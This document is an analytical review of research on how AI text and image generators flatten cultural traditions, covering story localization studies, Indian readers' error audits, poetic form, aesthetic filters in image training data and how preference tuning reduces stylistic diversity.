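Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, replaced close reading with a procedure that works on a much larger scale. They distinguish templated localization, which inserts local names and objects into a generic story, from holistic localization, which also changes the plot, setting and values. Five models wrote children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for a child of each of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

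The researchers first scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality by comparing how often the two occurred together with how often they would by chance. They then trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories, it achieved an F1 score of 0.968, compared with 0.005 for guessing. Next, they blanked out the most strongly associated words, removing more and more until the classifier did no better than guessing. They call the removed words cultural markers.

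Finally, they compared the remaining text in each pair of stories on the same topic, dividing the number of four-word sequences the stories shared by the number of different sequences in the two combined. "Arjun loved to play cricket" and "Timmy loved to play baseball" share no four-word sequence. Blanking out the names and sports turns both into "X loved to play X" and raises the similarity from 0 to 1. If models merely swap the local words in a shared template, removing those words should make stories for different countries more alike.

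| Model | Vocabulary removed | Similarity between nationalities, before | Similarity between nationalities, after | Similarity between nationalities as a share of similarity within one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 74% |

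Similarity rose for all five models, by 26% to 67%. Blanking out the same number of random words produced less similarity than blanking out the markers, so the blanks alone don't explain the increase. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the stories share a template that does not depend on culture.

The absolute similarities are tiny, though. Even with the markers removed, two GPT-4o mini stories for different countries shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so they were far from being copies with the names changed. The last column is more persuasive because it compares stories across nationalities with stories for the same nationality. Without the markers, stories for two different nationalities were at least 71% as similar as two stories for the same nationality, so the named country had only a modest effect on the rest of the wording.

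It did have some effect, which the classifier missed. Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories, which it could classify by names and places without learning subtler differences. A classifier trained on the blanked-out stories would be a harder test. The markers may also be less of a "small subset" than they appear. They make up 9% to 17% of the combined vocabulary of all 193 nationalities, but any one country's stories use only part of that vocabulary, so the markers could be a much larger share of the different words in those stories.

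Repeated phrases also don't necessarily mean a repeated plot. For all 193 nationalities, the researchers found the sequence "there lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, which is a stock opening in English children's fiction. Human authors use such phrases too, and the study has no human-written stories for comparison. The test would also miss a plot retold in different words. And a request for a story "for an Indian kid" is partly a request to adapt something for a particular reader, and changing the names is a reasonable way to do that.

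*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese genre fiction, compares plots more directly. It labels events by their function in the story, as Vladimir Propp did in his 1928 analysis of Russian folk tales. Given the opening of a battle story, the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote five continuations with the same sequence: a hero with amnesia learns something, the conflict escalates, the hero gains a power or a distinguishing mark, and the battle is decided. A comparison of words could easily have missed this repetition. Five continuations of one opening are a small sample, however, and the paper's conclusion that models can't comprehend narrative functions goes too far, since human genre writers also repeat plots, often on purpose.

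### What Indian readers noticed

Counting markers doesn't show whether the model used the right ones. For *TALES* (2026), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues asked people from across India to read stories set in their own regions and mark anything that misrepresented their culture. Nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys read stories by GPT-4. The researchers grouped the readers' objections into seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, linguistic errors and logical errors.

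Some of the objections point to specific cases of flattening. A story about a wedding in Kolkata used "rangoli", a term known throughout India, for the floor decoration that Bengalis call alpana. Another described the early morning music of a Kerala temple as Carnatic, the well-known classical music of southern India, but a participant said it should have been Sopanam. In both cases the model replaced a regional art with a better-known Indian one, much as ChatGPT replaced Ngunnawal art with dot painting. The marker-removal test would probably have counted "rangoli" and "Carnatic" as successful local detail.

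Participants also objected to the setting. In one story, a Kerala school had its own Kathakali group. A participant called this a cliché because the dance is too specialised to be performed casually at school. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because Kathakali does come from Kerala. One participant summed up the stories by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India."

Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 people from 71 places in India to measure how common such problems were. Each read five stories about their own area, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the 540 stories. The readers marked at least one problem in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story.

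The 88% figure includes spelling mistakes and lapses of logic, so it does not measure how many stories misrepresent a culture. The readers also knew they were looking for errors, only one person judged each story, and there were no human-written stories to show how many objections a local author's work would draw. A more relevant figure is the average number of cultural inaccuracies readers marked per story, which was 0.8 in English.

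That average fell to 0.7 in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, and to 0.4 in nine languages with less training text, such as Odia and Sindhi. It fell because the stories in these languages mentioned fewer culturally specific things, such as dishes, garments and rituals, which left fewer chances for error. The total number of problems rose steeply, mostly because of linguistic errors.

The same trade-off appeared between models. Counting errors alone would favor Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fewest problems per story (3.5) but also the fewest culturally specific items (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro included 87 such items and misrepresented 4.5% of them, and readers found its stories the most relatable.

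Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' comments into 1,683 questions, such as where in Manipur a certain statue stands, and asked the same models to answer them. Average accuracy was 77% in English and 60% in Indian languages. The researchers conclude that the models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it when writing a story.

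The evidence that models know the details they get wrong in stories is stronger for English. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the English questions based on its own mistakes, but only 57% of those in Indian languages. However, about 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, which makes guessing easier. A question about Bengali floor decoration also gives the model a cue that a request for a wedding story doesn't. Still, if a model knows the word "alpana" but writes "rangoli", a shortage of training data can't be the only cause of the error.

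### Three Indian traditions

These studies asked for stories about places, while Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked for works from three named traditions. The first is the epic of Pabuji, a Rajasthani hero who vows to protect cattle. Performer-priests called Bhopas sing the epic in front of a painted scroll. The second is Sangam poetry, which Tamil poets composed between about 300 BCE and 300 CE. It includes *akam*, poems of love and inner life, and *puram*, poems of war and public life. The third is Bengali folk tales, represented by Lal Behari Day's 1883 English collection, in which village women often drive the plot.

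Rathore gathered 11 passages from the Pabuji epic, 21 from Sangam poetry and 10 from Day's tales, all in English. Rathore then gave Claude Sonnet and Gemini three kinds of prompt for each tradition. One named the tradition in English, one described its themes in English, and one repeated the basic request in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. Running each prompt three times on each model produced 54 outputs of about 150 to 200 words each.

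To score fidelity, Rathore used a version of the encoder Sentence-BERT to compute an embedding for every text. The average embedding of a tradition's real passages served as its reference point, and an output's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that average:

| Tradition | Named in English | Described in English | Regional language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pabuji epic | 0.752 | 0.708 | 0.468 (Hindi) |
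| Sangam poetry | 0.650 | 0.582 | 0.504 (Tamil) |
| Bengali folk tales | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.393 (Bengali) |

For both models, the outputs were on average closer to the requested tradition than to the other two, so the models distinguished between the traditions. But the average outputs for different traditions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 with each other. Rathore considers these values too high for such different traditions and calls the result partial homogenisation.

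That conclusion needs a matching figure for the real works, but Rathore provides only a two-dimensional map, on which the three sets of real passages look well separated, and no similarity scores between them. If the averages for the real passages also have a similarity of about 0.6, the models have not reduced the differences between the traditions. Averaging also tends to raise similarity, because the peculiarities of individual texts cancel out. A third of the outputs in each average came from prompts in Indian languages. If the encoder handles those languages poorly, it may place Hindi, Tamil and Bengali texts close together because none of them is English.

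The same weakness undermines the study's most surprising result, that prompting in the regional language lowered fidelity by up to 27 percentage points. The reference passages were in English and the encoder was trained mainly on English, so even a flawless Bengali tale would probably have scored lower for being in Bengali. The 27 points are a fall of 0.27 in cosine similarity for Bengali folk tales, from an average of 0.67 with the two English prompts to 0.39, not the share of the tradition that was lost.

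Rathore acknowledged this problem and did no significance tests. A simple check would be to have the reference passages skillfully translated into Hindi, Tamil and Bengali and score the translations against the English versions. If the Hindi Pabuji passages also scored about 0.47, the encoder would account for the whole drop.

The high scores in English are also doubtful. Prompts that named the Pabuji epic scored higher than prompts that described its themes in detail, and Rathore suspects that the scores were raised by names such as "Pabuji" and "Marwar", which occur in both the prompts and the real passages. A researcher could test this with Bhatt and colleagues' method, by blanking out the names in the outputs and the real passages and measuring the remaining similarity.

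Rathore's result appears to conflict with *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025). Wang, Pan and colleagues asked four models to name people in various professions and to judge disputed social norms. Combining answers to prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, each with a cultural cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", increased diversity. For GPT-4o, the entropy of the named people's nationalities, ethnicities and regions rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1. Using the cultural cues with English prompts alone raised it only to 0.36.

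Both results could be true, because they measure different things. A list that combines American, Chinese and Japanese singers is diverse even if the singers from each country are clichéd choices. Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to fidelity, checking whether the Chinese people the models named existed in the stated profession. The names were valid 88% of the time with Chinese prompts and 73% with English ones.

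Chinese, however, has far more text online than most languages, and naming a real singer is easier than composing a Sangam poem. For Indian languages, *TALES* is better evidence than either study because native speakers judged the stories. It found that stories in Indian languages were less culturally specific and had more errors, which agrees with the direction of Rathore's results. Its results don't show how large the drop is, and they don't cover poetry or epic.

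### Metre, repetition and performance

Sentence embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so Rathore's score might hardly change if a model retold a Sangam love poem as a prose anecdote with the right hills and flowers. National themes and literary form need separate tests, and researchers have studied form much less, especially outside English.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 default to four-line stanzas when they write poems in English. Walsh, Preus and Gronski had the two models write 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles for *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024). Four-line stanzas made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, compared with 17% in a collection of human poems. The human collection had a different mix of forms, which may explain some of the gap, but GPT-4 once wrote five rhymed four-line stanzas even when asked for a limerick, which has five lines.

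A model can also follow a form too strictly. GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had 14 lines, while some human poets break the rule deliberately, including one who added a fifteenth line and described it there as a rebellion. A fidelity score based on line counts would be higher for GPT-4, although the human sonnets have more internal variety.

Newer models still repeat the same words and phrases across poems. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million English poems with 16 models and found the word "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. Models in the Ministral 3 family opened 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The study did not measure metre or whether the poems followed the requested form, and it took its topics and 15 forms from an English-language collection. It therefore provides almost no evidence about particular traditions,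 though its evidence of general repetition is strong.

Both studies include forms such as the haiku, but only in English. An English haiku can have the right number of syllables without showing how well a model writes Japanese verse.

*Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026) compared the form of human and generated poems. Modern Korean poets often avoid fixed metre and create rhythm through line breaks, so the researchers measured each poem's length and spacing, how much its line lengths varied, how many different grammatical endings closed its lines, and how often those endings explicitly connected one clause to the next. Human poems had more varied lines and endings and fewer explicit connections than generated ones.

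These five features were enough to tell most generated poems from human ones, even when the poems came from newer models. A simple classifier trained only on human poems and poems by the older GPT-4o was given pairs of poems, one human and one by GPT-5.2, and ranked them correctly 96% of the time. For Gemini 3, the figure was 83%.

The models could partly correct the flattening when given specific instructions. Park and colleagues turned the features into instructions, such as varying the line lengths and endings, and five experts ranked the results without knowing their source. Out of 80 points, GPT-5.2's ordinary poems averaged 26, its guided poems 45 and the human poems 49. As with the alpana, at least part of the flattening came from the model's default behavior rather than a limit on its ability.

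Each line of classical Arabic verse normally has two halves, both in one of 16 traditional metres. In *Shaer*, Abbas, Fakih and colleagues (2026) asked Yehia-7B, a model designed for Arabic, for poems in specified metres. An automatic classifier found the right metre in 26.5% of them. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 109,000 classical poems, the figure rose to 95.2%. Three language models acting as judges nevertheless gave the original version higher average marks for meaning, fluency and coherence. An audit that scored only content could therefore have ranked the original version higher, even though most of its poems were in the wrong metre.

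The fine-tuning data shows how an effort to improve fidelity can reduce internal variety. Abbas and colleagues began with 254,630 poems and kept 116,032. They removed colloquial verse, poems of more than 20 lines and any metre with fewer than 500 examples, which left 13 metres. Each choice had practical reasons, but a study of flattening would want to protect the rarest metres. The automatic scoring is also less reliable for rare variants of a metre, which the classifier often mistakes for the standard version. *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) also covers dialect poetry, and fine-tuning improved most of its results too, as judged by a language model.

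Work on other traditions is sparse. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models wrote collage-like poems and broke the rules of prosody. *Chandomitra* (2025), a project on Sanskrit verse, found only a couple of earlier studies, both of which rearranged existing prose to fit a metre. *Computational Social Linguistics for Telugu Cultural Preservation* (2025) reports that research on Telugu metre lacks standard datasets and evaluation methods. Most of this work is about building better generators or metre detectors, and it rarely tests whether a general-purpose model pulls one tradition toward another.

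Oral traditions pose a further problem because repetition can be part of the form. Singers of oral epics often reuse stock lines whenever a hero arms himself or mounts a horse. A faithful imitation would therefore have a low distinct *n*-gram score, and a model could raise its score by rewording every stock line, which would make the imitation less faithful. A performance of the Pabuji epic also includes singing and a painted scroll, which a comparison of texts cannot assess. Researchers could at least check whether a model uses the epic's stock lines in the right episodes. They would need transcripts in the language of the performance, because an English translation may remove the repetition.

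## Training data and aesthetic filters

Developers discard most of the images they collect from the web before training a generator, usually with automatic filters. Each step can remove a disproportionate share of a minority tradition's images, leaving the generator fewer examples to learn from.

### From the web to a training set

The best-documented example is LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion image-text pairs that developers used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, a non-profit, built it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how the builders collected images with alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

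Few images of a tradition enter the training data if its practitioners seldom post pictures online or deliberately keep their work offline. Many online pictures have no usable caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22% of home-page images had no alt text. Website owners also write alt text to rank higher in search results, so someone selling a Kurpie cut-out might caption it "Polish folk art" and leave out the region.

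Many developers next remove every pair whose caption is not in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training encoders with equal computing power on two datasets. One had only pairs with English captions, and the other had pairs in all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English. Any difference in accuracy therefore came mostly from the range of content rather than the language of the captions. Accuracy on landmarks around the world was 43.8% with the English pairs and 49.5% with pairs in all languages. On ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, accuracy was higher with the English pairs, at 70.4% to 68.2%. An encoder trained on English pairs mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower, an error similar to replacing a regional artistic tradition with a better-known one.

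The next filter checks whether the caption matches the picture. CLIP computes an embedding for each, and the developers keep the pair only if the two are similar enough. For English captions in LAION-5B, the cosine similarity had to be at least 0.28. This step cut about 50 billion pairs to 5.8 billion. It can remove pairs with accurate captions, because CLIP may not associate a correct local name with the picture. A picture of a Kurpie cut-out labelled "wycinanka kurpiowska" could fail while the same picture labelled "colourful paper rooster" passes. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) gives the yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house, as an example of a concept missing from the English pairs that CLIP scores highest.

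Hong and colleagues audited this filter on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another public collection, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity. In a random sample, 36% of the captions were in English, and 48% of the English pairs passed. These figures imply that only about 20% of the other pairs passed and that the English share rose to about 57%. Rarer languages tended to have lower pass rates, a pattern that Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller when they looked only at English text. They acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse alt text, so the filter may be removing captions that really are poor.

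A controlled experiment shows that the filter does damage whatever the reason. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained the same kind of encoder on 5 billion English pairs chosen at random and on 5 billion chosen by CLIP. Since both sets were in English, language can't explain the difference:

| Error rate | Random pairs | CLIP-filtered pairs |
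|---|---|---|
| Standard Western tests, average | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Culturally diverse tests, average | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| Naming landmarks around the world | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the country where a photograph was taken | 68.9% | 78.2% |

A developer who looked only at the Western tests would conclude that the filter had worked. But it did the most harm to the encoder's ability to tell countries apart, the test closest to separability. The photographs show landmarks and household objects, however, and the experiment doesn't show how much a generator would lose.

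The last step is often an aesthetic filter, which scores how attractive each picture is and removes those with low scores. Moderate differences between traditions at each step multiply. Suppose two traditions each start with 10,000 captioned pictures. For the first, 90% of the captions are in English, 48% of those pairs pass the matching filter, and 60% of the remainder pass the aesthetic one, which leaves 2,592 pictures. If the rates for the second are 20%, 40% and 30%, only 240 are left, so the first has almost 11 times as many.

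### How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor works

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the most influential aesthetic filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP first turns the picture into an embedding with entries *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and the predictor computes

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

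Training on rated pictures sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If CLIP does not encode a difference between two cut-outs, that difference cannot affect the predictor's scores. The weights are the same for every tradition, so if deep perspective made photographs popular with the raters, it would also raise the score of a Mughal miniature, even though flatness is not a flaw in a miniature. Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly better, but that this model's ranking of LAION's images looked best to the developers.

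*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the predictor, traces where the ratings came from. About 60% of the 428,632 training images were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site whose members entered and scored them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings, and the dataset's documentation includes a warning that they were largely Western. The last 6% were logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Most of the AI pictures and logos had only one rating each.

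Contest members also judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, and their scores were never meant to measure beauty in general. Photographs on unpleasant themes tended to score lower. Members disagreed most about unconventional photographs. The predictor learned from average scores, so a picture that everyone found mediocre could count the same as one that half the voters loved and half disliked.

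LAION used the predictor to score 2.37 billion images with English captions and published the results in overlapping subsets. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the subset that scored 5 or more. Researchers often use the 6.5 subset for fine-tuning.

### The museum audit

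Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and compared the museum's departments. The main results were:

| Department | Works | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
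| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Only 177 works in the collection scored 6.5 or higher, all by Western or Japanese artists. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze" and that its scores reflect white, Western tastes.

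They also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, most of them by Western artists active between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes had median scores of about 5.9, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings. No abstract painting reached 6.5. The French street-scene painter Edouard Cortès had 208 of 214 pictures pass, while Picasso had one of 762 and Salvador Dalí had none of 479.

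### Culture or medium

The museum's departments differ in medium as well as culture, so the results don't establish a bias against non-Western art. European Paintings contains flat, coloured pictures, while the African, American and Oceanian department contains many masks, carvings and vessels. Taylor and colleagues accept that the scores may partly reflect an advantage for flat, figurative art. The cultural gap almost disappears when the comparison is with European objects, as the median is 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and 4.71 for the African, American and Oceanian department. Greek and Roman art, the foundation of the Western canon, has the lowest median in the museum.

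None of the 6,191 African, American and Oceanian works or the 13,054 Islamic works reached 6.5, but this is weak evidence of a difference from European sculpture and decorative art, where only one of 37,709 works did. At that rate, the expected number of passes is 0.16 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, so zero is the most likely result for both. At the lower threshold of 6, Islamic art had a higher pass rate (0.11%) than European sculpture and decorative art (0.03%).

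The predictor's scores also depend on subject and style. They vary widely among the WikiArt paintings, which are nearly all Western, so the predictor is not simply rewarding Western art. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it measures photorealism, but 60 of the 177 top museum works were Japanese woodblock prints, which don't look like photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. The results from both collections fit better with the explanation that the predictor gives high scores to attractive views and portraits.

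The best hint of a cultural difference that medium doesn't explain is that none of the Asian department's Chinese or Indian paintings reached 6.5. But few works of any kind did, and the audit doesn't report how many Chinese or Indian paintings it included or their average score. The prints that passed are also among the most widely reproduced Asian pictures in the West, so CLIP's training data probably includes many copies of them.

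In LAION's own data, by contrast, captions that mention Asian or African communities were more common in the 6.5 subset, relative to chance, than captions that mention Europeans. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may favour pictures of Asian and African people, or that people may seldom mention that someone in a picture is white. In either case, these captions mostly describe who is in a picture rather than whose art it is, so the count would include a tourist's portrait of a Yoruba woman but could miss a Yoruba carving.

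Comparing works in the same medium would do much to show whether medium explains the African department's low scores. Researchers could take carved wooden figures from West Africa and medieval Europe, match them by size and condition, and use photographs with similar lighting and plain backgrounds. Equal median scores would make medium the likely explanation, while lower scores for the African figures would rule it out. For painting, researchers could compare Persian miniatures with European manuscript illuminations of similar subjects. The museum's records already list the medium and culture of its works, so a first version would need no new pictures. It should compare medians or whole distributions, because so few works reach 6.5. Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on art critiques by comparing only landscapes.

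Matching still leaves differences that researchers did not anticipate. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four aesthetic and preference scorers, points out that a pattern across a collection does not predict how a score responds to a controlled change in one image. Researchers could therefore photograph the same mask against a grey backdrop and again outdoors. If the outdoor photograph scored a full point higher, differences in photography would explain much of the museum result.

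The cause matters less for the immediate harm. A filter that removes carvings and textiles harms a tradition made up of them more than one that also has thousands of oil paintings, even if it treats carvings from both traditions alike. At the threshold of 5 used for the first Stable Diffusion, more than half the works in 15 of the museum's 19 departments would fail, while most of the European paintings would pass. The filter can also narrow a tradition that does well. If Hokusai's and Hiroshige's landscapes pass and most other Japanese art doesn't, a generator may learn to draw Japanese art well but with little variety.

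The remedy depends on the cause. A separate threshold for each medium would correct a penalty on sculpture, but would not help African sculpture if the predictor scores it below European sculpture. Taylor and colleagues also caution that adding more minority art to training data can do harm, which a later section discusses.

### Other predictors and current models

Different predictors make different mistakes. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on the image generator made by the Chinese company Baidu, compares Baidu's own predictor with three others. The LAION predictor scored AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots too highly, while two newer predictors, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, favoured black-and-white photographs. Baidu illustrates these biases with a few chosen pictures, which don't show how common the biases are. The high scores for anime are another reason to doubt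 that the LAION predictor simply measures photorealism.

Baidu then tested the predictors on 1,000 images that people with backgrounds in art, design and photography had ranked by repeatedly choosing the more attractive of two pictures. The rank correlation with these judgements was 0.29 for the LAION predictor, 0.43 for ArtiMuse, 0.45 for UniPercept and 0.74 for Baidu's own. Baidu's predictor had an advantage because the company trained it on its own annotations and designed the test. Annotators had to pass an "aesthetic calibration test", which probably screened out people with unusual taste. Almost half the images were ordinary photographs, and no category was devoted to traditional painting, sculpture or textiles. The higher score therefore gives little reason to expect fairer treatment of minority art.

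ERNIE-Image's data pipeline partly protects rare content. Baidu sorts its images into 10,000 visual categories and limits how far the largest can dominate training. But categories with higher average aesthetic scores get more weight, and within each category the higher-scoring images appear more often. A rare craft could benefit from having its own category but lose much of that benefit if its images score low. If Kurpie and Łowicz cut-outs share a category, the balancing would not protect the rarer of the two. A vision-language model also writes all the captions, which could help images with useless alt text but could also replace a correct local name with a generic description.

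Baidu discloses more than many companies, but says only that the images came from an "internal data pool", so outsiders can't count how many works from any tradition entered the pool or survived filtering. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes the training data only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION later released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Nobody outside the companies knows how many current generators use either version, or a filter like LAION's.

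These studies also don't test how filters affect generated art. Hong and colleagues counted which pairs a filter removed, Pouget and colleagues trained encoders, as did Wang and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues scored existing pictures. A direct test would be to train two small generators on equal numbers of images from the same pool, one with an aesthetic filter and one without, and compare their work in several named traditions. This would show how much of the flattening begins with the filter, and it would cost far less than training a commercial model.

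## Preference tuning in language models

Preference tuning, which follows the first training run, can make an artistic tradition rarer in a model's outputs even if the tradition's works passed the data filters. It rewards the model for outputs that raters like, and even a mild preference for one style can nearly eliminate another.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Suppose a model starts with a probability π₀(*y*) for each possible response *y* to a prompt, and a reward model gives each response a reward *r*(*y*). If developers tuned the model to maximise reward alone, it would learn to give only the highest-scoring response. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The tuning looks for new probabilities π that maximise

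Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model matches the old one and grows as the two differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

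β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

Only the last sum depends on π. It is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when π is the same as π*. The optimum is therefore π*, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). For any two responses *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a model writes 90% of its poems in a majority style and 10% in a minority style, and every poem in a style gets the same reward. If the two styles get equal rewards, the ratio stays at nine to one. If the majority style gets 0.5 more and β is 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The minority style's share then falls from 10% to about 0.07%. Someone who asked for 100 poems would have about a 7% chance of seeing any in the minority style.

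This can happen even if raters only slightly prefer the majority style. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks *a* over *b* is 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))). If the majority style's reward is higher by 0.5, raters choose it 62% of the time, but the tuned model produces it more than 99.9% of the time.

The result is very sensitive to β. With the same gap and a β of 1, the minority style would keep about 6% of the output. A gap of 0.5 in favour of the minority style, with β at 0.1, would instead raise its share to 94%.

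GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that the usual objective itself leads to a loss of diversity, even when training works as intended. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that was possible before tuning keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but most users will never see a style that appears once in 1,300 poems.

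The formula describes the best possible outcome of the tuning objective, which real training may not reach. Some developers also drop the penalty, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

### Whether raters prefer the familiar

For a minority style to lose out, something has to lower its reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a general reason, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional responses even when others are just as good. Using the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of familiarity, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

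r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good responses, tuning therefore raises their pre-tuning probabilities to a power above one and rescales them. If α equals β, the power is two. A majority style with a 90% share and a minority style with 10% then get 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the minority style's share falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect if it applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

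This calculation treats each style as a single response, but the power applies to each poem separately. If the majority style's 90% is spread over nine times as many poems as the minority's 10%, every poem is equally likely, and squaring the probabilities leaves the 90/10 split unchanged. The argument implies a loss of unusual texts, but that would mean losing a minority tradition only if the model assigns lower probability to that tradition's individual texts. This is plausible for a tradition with little training data, but it needs checking.

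To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated a chatbot's answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though GPT-4 made the judgements in one of them.

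This is good evidence that more typical answers tend to get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that raters like typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer writing may also be more predictable.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, an α of 0.57 implies a power of about 1.03 rather than two. Even a power this close to one could matter, because whole texts differ so much in probability. If one text's tokens are typically twice as likely as another's, tuning would favour it by a further factor of about 52. But nobody has measured how much less typical a Sangam poem is than a rhymed English one, so the size of the effect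 on any tradition is unknown.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. Instead of one poem, the user asks for, for example, five poems with the probability of each. A tuned model tends to give the most typical poem when asked for only one. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a set with probabilities produces something closer to the range the model learned in its initial training. The user can also ask for responses with probabilities below a chosen level, which pushes the model further toward unusual ones.

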